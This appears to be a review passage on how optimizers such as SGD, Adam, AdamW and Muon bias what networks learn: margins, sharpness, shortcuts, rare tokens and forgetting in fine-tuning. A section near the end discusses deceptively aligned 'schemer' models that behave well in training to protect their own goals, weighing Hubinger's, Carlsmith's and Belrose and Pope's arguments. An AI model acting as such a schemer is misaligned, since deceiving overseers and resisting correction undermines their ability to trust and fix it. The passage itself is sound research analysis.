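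In their main experiment, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 2,048 images and stopping at a loss of 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam reached the largest max-norm margins, and Muon reached the largest singular-value margin. Signum's max-norm margin was larger than Adam's, as expected if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign steps.

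In privacy attacks, researchers have reconstructed training examples from a network's weights using the Euclidean KKT conditions for gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether such attacks work on networks trained with Adam or Muon. If an attack built on those Euclidean conditions failed on an Adam-trained model, that would be weak evidence that the model keeps its data private.

### AdamW's bound on the weights

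AdamW's weight decay stops the weights from growing forever. At each step, decay pulls a weight w towards zero by ηλ|w|, while a sign step moves it by at most η. Decay cancels a full step away from zero when |w| = 1/λ, so any weight larger than that shrinks.

*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if full-batch AdamW with β₁ ≤ β₂ converges, and its learning rate never increases and has a divergent sum, then the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If the loss is also convex, the limit minimizes the loss within those bounds. For the single point (2, 1) with logistic loss and λ = 0.1, AdamW pushes both weights to 10, which is in the direction (1, 1), while SGD with weight decay ends up along (2, 1).

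The theorem applies to any architecture with a continuously differentiable loss, but it may not rule out many solutions for language models. A bound of 10 is far above the size of a typical weight in such a model. If no weight is at the bound, the KKT conditions only require the gradient to be zero, which is true at every minimum. Xie and Li also doubt that weights reach the bound when gradients are very noisy.

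They tested the bound on a two-layer transformer trained for 12,800 full-batch steps, with λ set to 1 or 2. The largest weight stayed near or below 1/λ when β₁ and β₂ were equal and when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. It exceeded the bound with the default β₂ = 0.999, which can make individual Adam steps much larger than η. The weight decay was strong enough for these steps to affect the result.

### Flat and sharp solutions

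Solutions also differ in sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change a little. Solutions where it rises slowly are called flat. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) found that the finite steps of gradient descent favour flat solutions. To a good approximation, gradient descent on the loss L follows the gradient flow of a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient.

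A one-weight loss, L = aθ²/2, shows where the extra term comes from. Each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. Gradient flow over the same time η multiplies it by e^(−ηa), which is slightly larger. Gradient flow matches gradient descent if the curvature a is replaced by −log(1 − ηa)/η, or approximately a + ηa²/2. This adds ηa²θ²/4 to the loss, which is η/4 times the squared gradient.

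The penalty grows with the curvature a, so it pushes training away from sharp regions. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the approximation requires a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate. For SGD, Smith and colleagues derived a similar penalty on the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, carried out the same analysis for Adam. When ε is negligible and the batch is the full dataset, the extra term is

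(η/2) [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] ‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The sign of the bracket depends on the settings. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 it is 19 − 1,999, so the whole coefficient is −990η. Instead of penalizing large gradients, Adam then slows their decline. Lowering β₂ to 0.95 changes the coefficient to −10η. It is zero when β₁ = β₂ and positive when β₁ is larger. When ε is large compared with the gradients, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and again penalizes the squared gradient.

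The sign is negative because v lags behind m, which shortens Adam's steps as gradients shrink and so slows its movement into flat regions. In experiments with full-batch Adam on small images, Cattaneo and colleagues found that both convolutional networks and vision transformers were less accurate on new data when the predicted effect was stronger.

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied Adam after the training loss has become small, when gradient noise makes the weights wander among solutions that fit the data equally well. Adam does reduce sharpness in this phase, but by a measure that depends on how it rescales its updates, so it ends up at different solutions from SGD. In a simple model of sparse regression, Adam's solutions were sparser and generalized better than SGD's.

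The two analyses are compatible because Cattaneo and colleagues describe the effect of Adam's lag without noise, while Li and colleagues describe the effect of noise over a long time near a minimum. The claim that Adam finds sharper solutions than SGD therefore needs a stated measure of sharpness, stage of training, and values for β₁ and β₂.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how sharp a solution can be. On the one-weight loss above, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηa, so training diverges if the curvature a exceeds 2/η. In deep networks trained on full batches, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the approximation behind the gradient penalty is unreliable because the steps are no longer small compared with the curvature.

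In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with Adam. The preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, levels off near 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η when β₁ = 0.9, where η is the learning rate. They observed the same plateau with eight adaptive optimizers on a fully connected image classifier. Since the limit applies to the rescaled curvature, Adam, unlike SGD with a fixed learning rate, allows the ordinary sharpness to keep rising as long as v, the running average of squared gradients, rises too.

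This finding is mainly experimental. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses Adam's exact steps on diagonal quadratic losses and checks the predictions on neural networks. It also cites evidence that mini-batch SGD has its own edge of stability, determined by the curvature along the mini-batch gradients rather than by the full-batch Hessian.

### How far a short fine-tuning run gets

The margin results describe a limit in which the starting weights no longer matter, but fine-tuning starts from weights that encode nearly everything the model can do. Suppose the model for the point (2, 1) starts at (−3, 4), where its output is −2, which is wrong. Gradient descent can raise the output to 3, with a loss of about 0.05, by adding (2, 1) to the weights to get (−1, 5). Sign steps reach the same output at about (−1.3, 5.7). Both results are still much closer in direction to the starting weights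 than to their limits, (2, 1) and (1, 1). To come within 10 degrees of (2, 1), gradient descent would have to reduce the loss to about 10⁻²⁷.

The optimizers nevertheless made different changes from the first step onward. Gradient descent made the change with the smallest Euclidean length, and the sign steps made the one with the smallest max-norm. For short runs, this difference is more informative than the limiting margin.

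AdamW's bound also has little effect over a short run. In an illustrative run of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, sign steps can move each weight by at most 0.01 in total, and the decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1%. A weight outside the bound would need about a million steps to lose most of its excess.

It is harder to judge whether fine-tuning reaches the edge of stability. A lower learning rate raises the sharpness threshold, but smaller gradients reduce v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which raises the preconditioned sharpness toward that threshold. Only measurements during fine-tuning can show which effect is larger.

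| Result | Strength of the evidence | Relevance to a short fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent's Euclidean margin (Soudry and colleagues) | Theorem for linear models, with weaker versions for homogeneous deep networks | Very low, since the margin improves only logarithmically |
| Adam's max-norm margin (Zhang, Zou and Cao; Gronich and Vardi) | Theorems for linear models and smooth homogeneous deep networks, without ε | Low, unless many passes over a small dataset bring the loss close to zero |
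| Loss of that bias at batch size one (Baek and colleagues) | Theorem for special datasets in linear models, plus small experiments | Low for the limit, but v differs from its full-batch value throughout the run |
| AdamW's bound on the weights (Xie and Li) | Theorem for deep networks with smooth losses, if full-batch training converges | Very low at small learning rates |
| Gradient descent's penalty on large gradients (Barrett and Dherin) | Approximation for smooth losses, including deep networks | Applies from the first step, but is weak at small learning rates |
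| Adam's penalty or its reverse (Cattaneo and colleagues) | Theorem for smooth losses, including deep networks | The formula above needs a few thousand steps to become accurate at β₂ = 0.999, and far fewer at 0.95 |
| Adam's own form of sharpness (Li and colleagues) | Theory near minima, with a toy model of sparse regression | Low, since it needs long training after the loss is small |
| Adam's edge of stability (Cohen and colleagues) | Observation in deep networks on full batches | Unknown |

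## Does Adam share SGD's preference for simple features?

A feature is a property of the input that a network can use to choose its output, such as the shape of a bird or the colour behind it. Training data often contain several features that predict the right answer, and simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest of them. This bias is harmful when the simplest feature has a spurious correlation with the answer, meaning one that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.

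*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD learns a shortcut first in the following task. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct label is −x₁x₂, so a network needs two coordinates to compute it. The shortcut is a third coordinate, x₃, which equals the label on most examples. If it does so on 95% of them, a model that outputs x₃ has 95% average accuracy but gets every example in the remaining group wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any such group, which is zero for this model.

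One way to define "simple" is by description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of bits needed to describe a rule to the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits per example to correct its errors. If the exact rule takes 200 more bits to describe, the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 700 examples, and the exact rule does after that. More data can therefore rule out a shortcut, although it can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

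Under a second definition, a network prefers simple features if it learns them first. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained with SGD learn differences between class averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, then subtler statistics. Language models, which developers mostly train with Adam, also learn early which word tends to follow which. *Position* cautions that networks may actually prefer frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in most data. That would matter here because SGD and Adam treat rare patterns very differently.

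### Straight and bent boundaries

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a task on which gradient descent and Adam learn different rules. In one version, the negative class is a cluster of points around (−0.375, 0), and the positive class is two clusters around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line through the origin separates the classes fairly well using only the first coordinate. The best boundary also uses the second coordinate and bends to the left above and below the origin, because a point far above or below the origin probably belongs to a positive cluster even if it lies slightly left of the line.

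The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron outputs w·x when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the outputs of half the neurons and subtracts those of the other half. For the proofs, the researchers assumed unlimited data and a loss that decreases as the output agrees more with the label, so the weights keep growing and only their directions matter.

Under gradient flow, the data push the added neurons to the right. Once a neuron points mostly right, it responds about equally to both positive clusters, so their upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. All the added neurons end up pointing along (1, 0) and all the subtracted ones along (−1, 0). The output then depends only on the first coordinate, and the boundary is the vertical line.

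A sign step makes the small remaining vertical push as large as the horizontal one. An added neuron that initially points upward moves by η(1, 1) at every step and ends up on the diagonal, and one that initially points downward ends up on the other diagonal. For the subtracted neurons, the vertical push changes sign at each step and averages out, so they still end up along (−1, 0). Adding up the neurons gives a bent boundary where 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. At the point (−0.1, 0.5), for example, 3x₁ + |x₂| is 0.2, so the network trained with sign steps classifies the point as positive, which matches the nearest cluster, while the network trained with gradient flow classifies it as negative.

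The proof covers Adam only with both running averages switched off. For Adam with very long averages, Vasudeva and colleagues proved a result for a version of the data without noise, in which each cluster is a single point. The contrast between gradient descent and Adam is weaker in that case. At the proportions used above, about 15% of neurons lie off the horizontal axis under gradient descent and about 30% under Adam, according to their formulas.

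The bent boundary also made little difference to accuracy. With 5,000 training points, Adam scored 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent on new data, and about 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was still more bent than SGD's, but less so than with full batches.

### Shortcuts in image and text data

The gaps were much larger when a shortcut in the training data failed on the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small network with each optimizer to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on the rest. Both networks were trained to the same loss. The colours were then swapped in the test images, and the SGD network classified 66.6% of them correctly, compared with 86% for the Adam network.

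In a harder task, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks relied heavily on the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71% with SGD and 85% with Adam. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs that they did not use before retraining, and the Adam network had learned more. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, Adam's advantage before retraining almost disappeared (0.2% with Adam, 0% with SGD).

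The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard datasets, which is closer to how developers adapt language models. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.4 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
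| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 67.6 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 71.2 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 62.9 | 66.3 | 43.7 | 69.6 |

Adam did better in all eight comparisons, but some of them are weak evidence. Its CelebA result with large batches varied by about 8 points between runs. In the small-batch runs on text, the researchers tried only one learning rate for SGD. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points below Adam's, so it had probably learned the whole task less well. The researchers tuned both optimizers more thoroughly for large batches, but the best values they found for Adam's β₁ and β₂ were close to 0 or equal to 0.5, far below the defaults. With those values, Adam is closer to plain sign descent than to the version developers normally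 use.

On a synthetic task, Adam and SGD both learned a shortcut early in training. The true rule combined eight bits, and the shortcut was a single other bit that agreed with the rule 90% of the time. As training continued, the Adam network largely lost the shortcut and learned the true rule, while the SGD network kept the shortcut and learned only part of the rule. The size of this difference depended on the starting weights. At comparable training loss, a retrained last layer could recover the true rule with a correlation of 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam with one initialization, but 0.75 and 0.84 with PyTorch's default.

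### When Adam loses its advantage

Adam's bent boundary depends on how the data line up with the coordinate axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the Gaussian clusters by less than six degrees, and Adam then learned a straight boundary. For almost every angle, this boundary was further from the best one than gradient descent's. This happens because the rotation turns the main direction (1, 0) into about (0.995, 0.098), and a sign step turns that into (1, 1), 45 degrees off the original axis. Gradient descent's boundary rotates with the data. The researchers proved that for any such rotation, some dataset of this kind causes this problem for Adam. They also showed that choosing the axes from the gradients restores the bent boundary.

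SGD's preference can also be an advantage. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one lit pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, and the researchers report that SGD could also beat Adam. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger in the data, which was the digit's shape when the pixel was faint and the pixel when it was bright. Muon learned both at about the same time.

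The theory behind this explanation comes from networks without nonlinearities, which learn a task as a set of separate components of different strengths. Gradient flow from small weights learns the components one by one, each in a time inversely proportional to its strength s. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. A component 100 times weaker than another takes 100 times as long under gradient flow, but a tenth as long under simplified Muon.

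Learning one thing at a time can help a network find structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD did nearly as well on steps of −2 as on steps of 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that this contrast depends on batch size. When noise dominates, Muon's average update, like Adam's, again depends on the size of the gradient, so strong components grow faster than weak ones. They derived this for Muon in linear networks, where small batches did restore one-by-one learning. In larger models, effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses, rose with batch size. But in a language model with 162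 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised total effective rank by at most 0.6%.

The effect of noise is also consistent with the less bent boundary that Vasudeva and colleagues saw with batches of 50. This effect suggests that adaptive optimizers differ from SGD more in large-batch pretraining than in small-batch fine-tuning. The text results in the table suggest the opposite, though that may be because SGD was poorly tuned.

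### Rare classes and tokens

Adam differs from SGD more reliably on rare outputs. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) found that when training a small GPT-2 model, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam lowered the loss on both common and rare tokens.

An experiment tested whether rarity was the cause, using an image dataset with half its images in 10 common classes and half in about 10,000 classes of five examples each. Gradient descent learned the common half and almost none of the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

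Their simplest model gives each class k its own weight w and a loss of w²/2, multiplied by the class's frequency π. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the weight by 1 − ηπ, where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is set so that one step solves the most common class. The weight of a class 1,000 times rarer then shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. Raising η much further would make the common class unstable. The size of a sign step doesn't depend on π, so both weights move at the same speed. Taking the sign also changes the direction of the overall update, and in their tests on one layer of a transformer, this mattered more than momentum or rescaling the whole step.

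Gradient descent does not always learn rare classes slowly. Kunstner and colleagues note that it fits all classes quickly if the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, because it then learns each example separately. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that sign descent scales better with vocabulary size than gradient descent when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, but worse when frequencies fall off faster. Muon may handle rare classes better than Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) proves for a one-layer model that Muon learns common and rare classes evenly, whereas Adam's errors can differ widely between classes depending on how the model represents them.

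These experiments concern rare outputs, and a harmful document may consist entirely of common words. The results therefore don't show that Adam also learns a few harmful documents in a large dataset faster than SGD does.

### Feature learning in wide networks

Much theory describes networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network trains in one of two regimes, depending on how its starting weights and learning rates scale with width. In the kernel regime, each neuron changes so little that training only reweights the features the network started with, while in the feature-learning regime the features themselves change. In *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), Yang and Littwin showed that essentially the same division holds for any adaptive optimizer, so using Adam does not by itself move a wide network into or out of the kernel regime.

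The learning rates that produce each regime differ between SGD and Adam. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n inputs. A sign step moves each incoming weight by η, and if these moves line up with the inputs, the neuron's total changes by an amount proportional to nη. Adam's learning rate for such a layer must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep that change steady as the network gets wider. SGD needs a different rule because the gradients themselves change size with width. If an experiment widens a network without adjusting each optimizer's learning rate, any difference it finds may come from the regimes rather than the optimizers.

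### Features along individual coordinates

Adam may also affect where a transformer stores its features. The layers pass information through the residual stream, a long vector that each layer reads and adds to. Apart from details of normalization, nothing in the architecture favours one coordinate of this vector over another. Rotating the vector, and the matrices that read and write it to match, would leave the outputs unchanged. Yet in trained models a few coordinates take extremely large values.

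In their 2023 report *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah ruled out layer normalization and the rounding of numbers as causes of the large values. That left Adam as the most likely cause, because its steps depend on the choice of axes. Transformers also trained well when the researchers inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. The large values then appeared inside the layers' computations but not in the residual stream, so the model does not need them there. Adam is a plausible explanation, but the evidence rests on ruling out alternatives. If it is right, researchers who interpret models by reading single coordinates are partly seeing an effect of the optimizer, and they might not see that effect in a model trained with a method that does not depend on the axes.

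### How much of the bias comes from the architecture

All these differences could be small next to a preference that every optimizer shares. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) tested this by comparing training with random sampling. If you draw a network's weights at random many times and keep only the draws that fit the training data perfectly, some labellings of new inputs will turn up far more often than others, because many more settings of the weights produce them. The researchers estimated these probabilities and compared them with how often training found the same labellings.

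The two agreed broadly, even though the probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The likely labellings tended to be simple ones that generalized well. The agreement also held for Adam, RMSProp and two other adaptive optimizers. Most of the simplicity bias in these networks therefore seems to come from the architecture and the random starting weights, with the optimizer having a smaller effect.

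This is compatible with the results of Vasudeva and colleagues. A correction that is tiny compared with hundreds of orders of magnitude can still determine which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data about equally well, and datasets with shortcuts are built to contain two such rules. The comparison also assumes random starting weights. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the solutions near that model matter more than those common among random networks.

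### Simple goals and pretended alignment

Some arguments about dangerous AI rely on simplicity bias. They concern deceptively aligned models, or schemers, which pursue their own goals and behave well in training only so that training will not change those goals.

Evan Hubinger's 2022 essay *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of model that can score equally well in training: one that has the developers' intended goal, one that aims at whatever the developers want, and a schemer. The intended goal may be complicated, and so may an accurate pointer to what the developers want. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and can work out from that goal that it should behave well in training. Hubinger argues that if training favours simple models, it may therefore favour schemers. Hubinger adds that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, so a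 preference for fast computation would count against it.

Hubinger's argument assumes that training favours simple models, but it does not depend on SGD. If the findings of Mingard and colleagues extend to large models, that assumption holds roughly as well for Adam as it did for SGD. It is harder to connect the kind of simplicity they studied to the kind the argument needs. Their experiments concern functions that many settings of the weights produce, whereas Hubinger's argument concerns goals that are short to specify inside a model, and many weight settings need not produce such a goal.

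Hubinger also considers training in which the order of learning matters. A model might first acquire rough goals and only later understand that it is in training. If its goals are still wrong at that point, it could begin to scheme before training corrects them. This scenario depends much more on the optimizer. Adam speeds up the learning of rare outputs relative to common ones, and large-batch Muon learns strong and weak components together. Either optimizer could lead the model to understand its training earlier, which would favour scheming, or to learn the finer points of the intended goal earlier, which would work against it. The experiments above don't show which of these effects would be larger.

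In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith takes the simplicity argument seriously but doubts that it is strong, for reasons that do not depend on the optimizer. An advanced model already represents many possible goals, so pointing to a simple one may be only slightly easier than pointing to a complicated one, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires could outweigh that advantage.

Another argument that Carlsmith examines depends on the optimizer. If a model understands its training before it has a goal that earns full reward, training may move it to the nearest goal that does. Since many goals can motivate scheming, the nearest could be one of them. Which goal is nearest depends on how distance between weights is measured. As the example with the point (2, 1) showed, gradient descent makes the change with the smallest Euclidean length, while sign steps minimize the largest change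 to any single weight. The nearest goal for SGD may therefore not be the nearest for Adam, but this alone does not show which optimizer would be safer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a related argument in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The counting argument holds that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a really aligned model because many more goals lead to scheming. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks fail on new data, since most functions that fit a training set do badly on other data. Hubinger answered that one should count the ways of implementing each function rather than the functions themselves, because this gives simple functions more weight and so no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize.

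This dispute also remains when Adam replaces SGD. Networks trained with Adam generalize well too, so Belrose and Pope's objection to naive counting does not rest on any theorem about SGD. However, the objection does not show that the actual bias favours aligned models, because evidence that training favours some functions over others does not establish which goals those functions express.

Results from small classifiers cannot fill that gap. In the experiments on shortcuts, the researchers knew both rules in advance and could build test images on which the rules disagreed. But an aligned model and a competent schemer would give the same answers in training and on any test the schemer recognized as one. It is also unclear which of them corresponds to the shortcut. One could describe honest behaviour as the simple rule and scheming as the complex one, or describe a crude goal as simple and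 human values as complex. Adam's resistance to shortcuts would count against alignment on the first description and in favour of it on the second.

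## Does fine-tuning with Adam forget more than fine-tuning with SGD?

Fine-tuning usually makes a model worse at some of what it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. For language models, they mostly measure it as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, and sometimes as the drop in accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the new task.

A fair test uses the matched-loss comparison described earlier and measures the loss on the old data. A fuller version trains with each optimizer at many learning rates, plots every checkpoint by its losses on the new and old data, and compares the best trade-offs each optimizer achieved.

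Pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the gradient s is close to zero, so the earlier formula for side effects, s · Dg, is little help with this kind of forgetting, and the curvature matters more. As *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out, the pretraining loss then rises by about ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss.

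Suppose a model has two weights and a task gradient of (1, 0.1), and each optimizer lowers the task loss by 0.1. To first order, SGD moves the weights by about 0.099 and 0.0099, while sign steps move both by 0.091. If the pretraining loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 100 along the second, SGD raises it by 0.01 and sign steps raise it by 0.42. With the curvatures swapped, SGD raises it by 0.49 and sign steps still raise it by 0.42. Either optimizer can therefore cause more forgetting, depending on which directions have high curvature in the pretraining loss.

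### An early test on small networks

In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton trained shallow networks on one example at a time. On two image datasets, they alternated training between two pairs of classes, switching once the network had held 90% running accuracy for five steps. This rule matched the optimizers on accuracy but not on loss. In two other tests, the networks predicted future rewards in simple control problems.

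They measured forgetting in four ways. Retention is the accuracy on the first pair of classes after the network has learned the second. Relearning is how much faster the network masters the first pair the second time. Activation overlap is the extent to which two inputs activate the same hidden neurons. Pairwise interference is the change in error on one example after an update on another, and s · Dg approximates this change.

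The optimizers' rankings depended heavily on how forgetting was measured. On handwritten digits, networks trained with RMSProp retained far more than the others, but those trained with SGD relearned fastest. On images of clothing, networks retained almost nothing with any optimizer, and those trained with SGD again relearned fastest. Adam did poorly on both measures and ranked in the top two only once across all the tests. Ashley and colleagues concluded that SGD without momentum was the safest choice when forgetting is a concern.

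Adam's division by √v doesn't seem to explain why it forgot so much on the digits, because RMSProp performs the same division and forgot the least. Momentum is a more likely cause there, since SGD also forgot more as its momentum increased. However, these networks started from random weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model pretrained for months.

### SGD and AdamW on language models

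Two studies from 2026 compared SGD with AdamW on language models, with opposite results. In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M for 64 steps on Python code, mathematics, text about music, and chat. They compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss and measured forgetting on educational web text. The table gives the loss on that text, with the "after" columns averaged over the four fine-tuning datasets.

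| Optimizer | GPT-2 small, before | GPT-2 small, after | Pythia-70M, before | Pythia-70M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.185 | 3.310 | 3.631 | 3.783 |
| AdamW | 3.142 | 3.304 | 3.528 | 3.811 |
| Muon | 3.144 | 3.409 | 3.515 | 4.111 |

Loss rose least with SGD on both models. But the SGD models started with a higher loss, having learned less of the web text, and Geetika and colleagues do not treat the SGD result as comparable. On GPT-2 small, the final loss was almost the same with SGD as with AdamW. On Pythia-70M, it was lower with SGD despite the worse start, mainly because fine-tuning on the code dataset raised the loss by 0.005 with SGD and 0.38 with AdamW. On the music text, SGD caused more forgetting than AdamW.

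The unequal starting losses are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the experiment, in which every run starts from the same AdamW-pretrained model. The captions instead describe models pretrained with each optimizer. If the captions are right, the experiment doesn't separate the optimizer's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 small once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instructions and code, using SGD and other optimizers at a range of learning rates. The models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well, but they forgot significantly more than models that had learned the tasks equally well with other optimizers. All the optimizers in each comparison started from the same checkpoint, so this is better evidence than SGD's small losses in the table, although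 it comes from one small architecture.

### Changing optimizers after pretraining

Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning forgets least when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. They tested one model pretrained with AdamW and one pretrained with Muon, and the matching optimizer gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting for all three kinds of data. AdamW also beat Muon when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics.

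This agrees with Geetika and colleagues' comparison of Muon and AdamW. Muon caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on GPT-2 small and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M. They attribute part of the gap to the switch away from AdamW.

Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. The inputs to each layer were much sparser in their AdamW-pretrained models than in the Muon-pretrained ones. A sign step can change each of a layer's outputs by at most η times the sum of the absolute inputs. For an input of length 1 in 100 dimensions, that sum is 1 if a single coordinate is active and 10 if all are equally active. Sign steps can therefore disturb old outputs less when activations are sparse, as they tend to be with Adam. Muon's step limits the length of the change in the output, and that limit depends only on the length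 of the input. The full theory relies on simplifying assumptions about the curvature and the activations.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trace the mismatch to the implicit biases described earlier, Adam's towards weights with a small max-norm and Muon's towards weights with a small largest singular value. They pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. Each model reached a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the new text when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The best learning rate was also lower when the optimizers differed, which suggests that large updates did more damage in that case.

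Before fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-2-7B averaged 63.5% on five commonsense benchmarks. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. The model trained with Muon also learned less mathematics, scoring 57.4% on a standard test compared with 61.7% for the one trained with Adam, so extra learning does not explain its extra forgetting.

LoRA narrowed the perplexity gap between the two optimizers by 78% on the Adam-pretrained model and by 39% on the Muon-pretrained one. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the gap in commonsense accuracy from 1.4 points to 0.8. Qu and colleagues argue that LoRA helps by limiting how far fine-tuning can change the pretrained weights. Consistent with this, Muon's disadvantage on mathematics returned at high LoRA ranks, where LoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning.

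Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can protect against forgetting better than LoRA does. Qu and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task, and Liu and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot less in that comparison. But when Liu and colleagues included lower learning rates, they could always find a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less than a given LoRA checkpoint and learned at least as much.

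### Does a mismatch hurt the final model?

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, varied the degree of mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. Each training step used a Muon update with a fixed probability and an AdamW update otherwise. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models at seven probabilities, from pure AdamW to pure Muon, then fine-tuned each model at each of the same seven on a broad mixture of instructions.

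With pure optimizers and a common learning rate, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by these amounts:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning with AdamW | Fine-tuning with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Muon | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning did not improve the final scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The AdamW-pretrained model forgot more when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW, but it scored higher (17.2 compared with 15.8). The difference disappeared when Zhao and colleagues used eight times as much pretraining data. They compared forgetting at equal learning rates rather than equal loss, so some of Muon's extra forgetting may come from learning more during fine-tuning.

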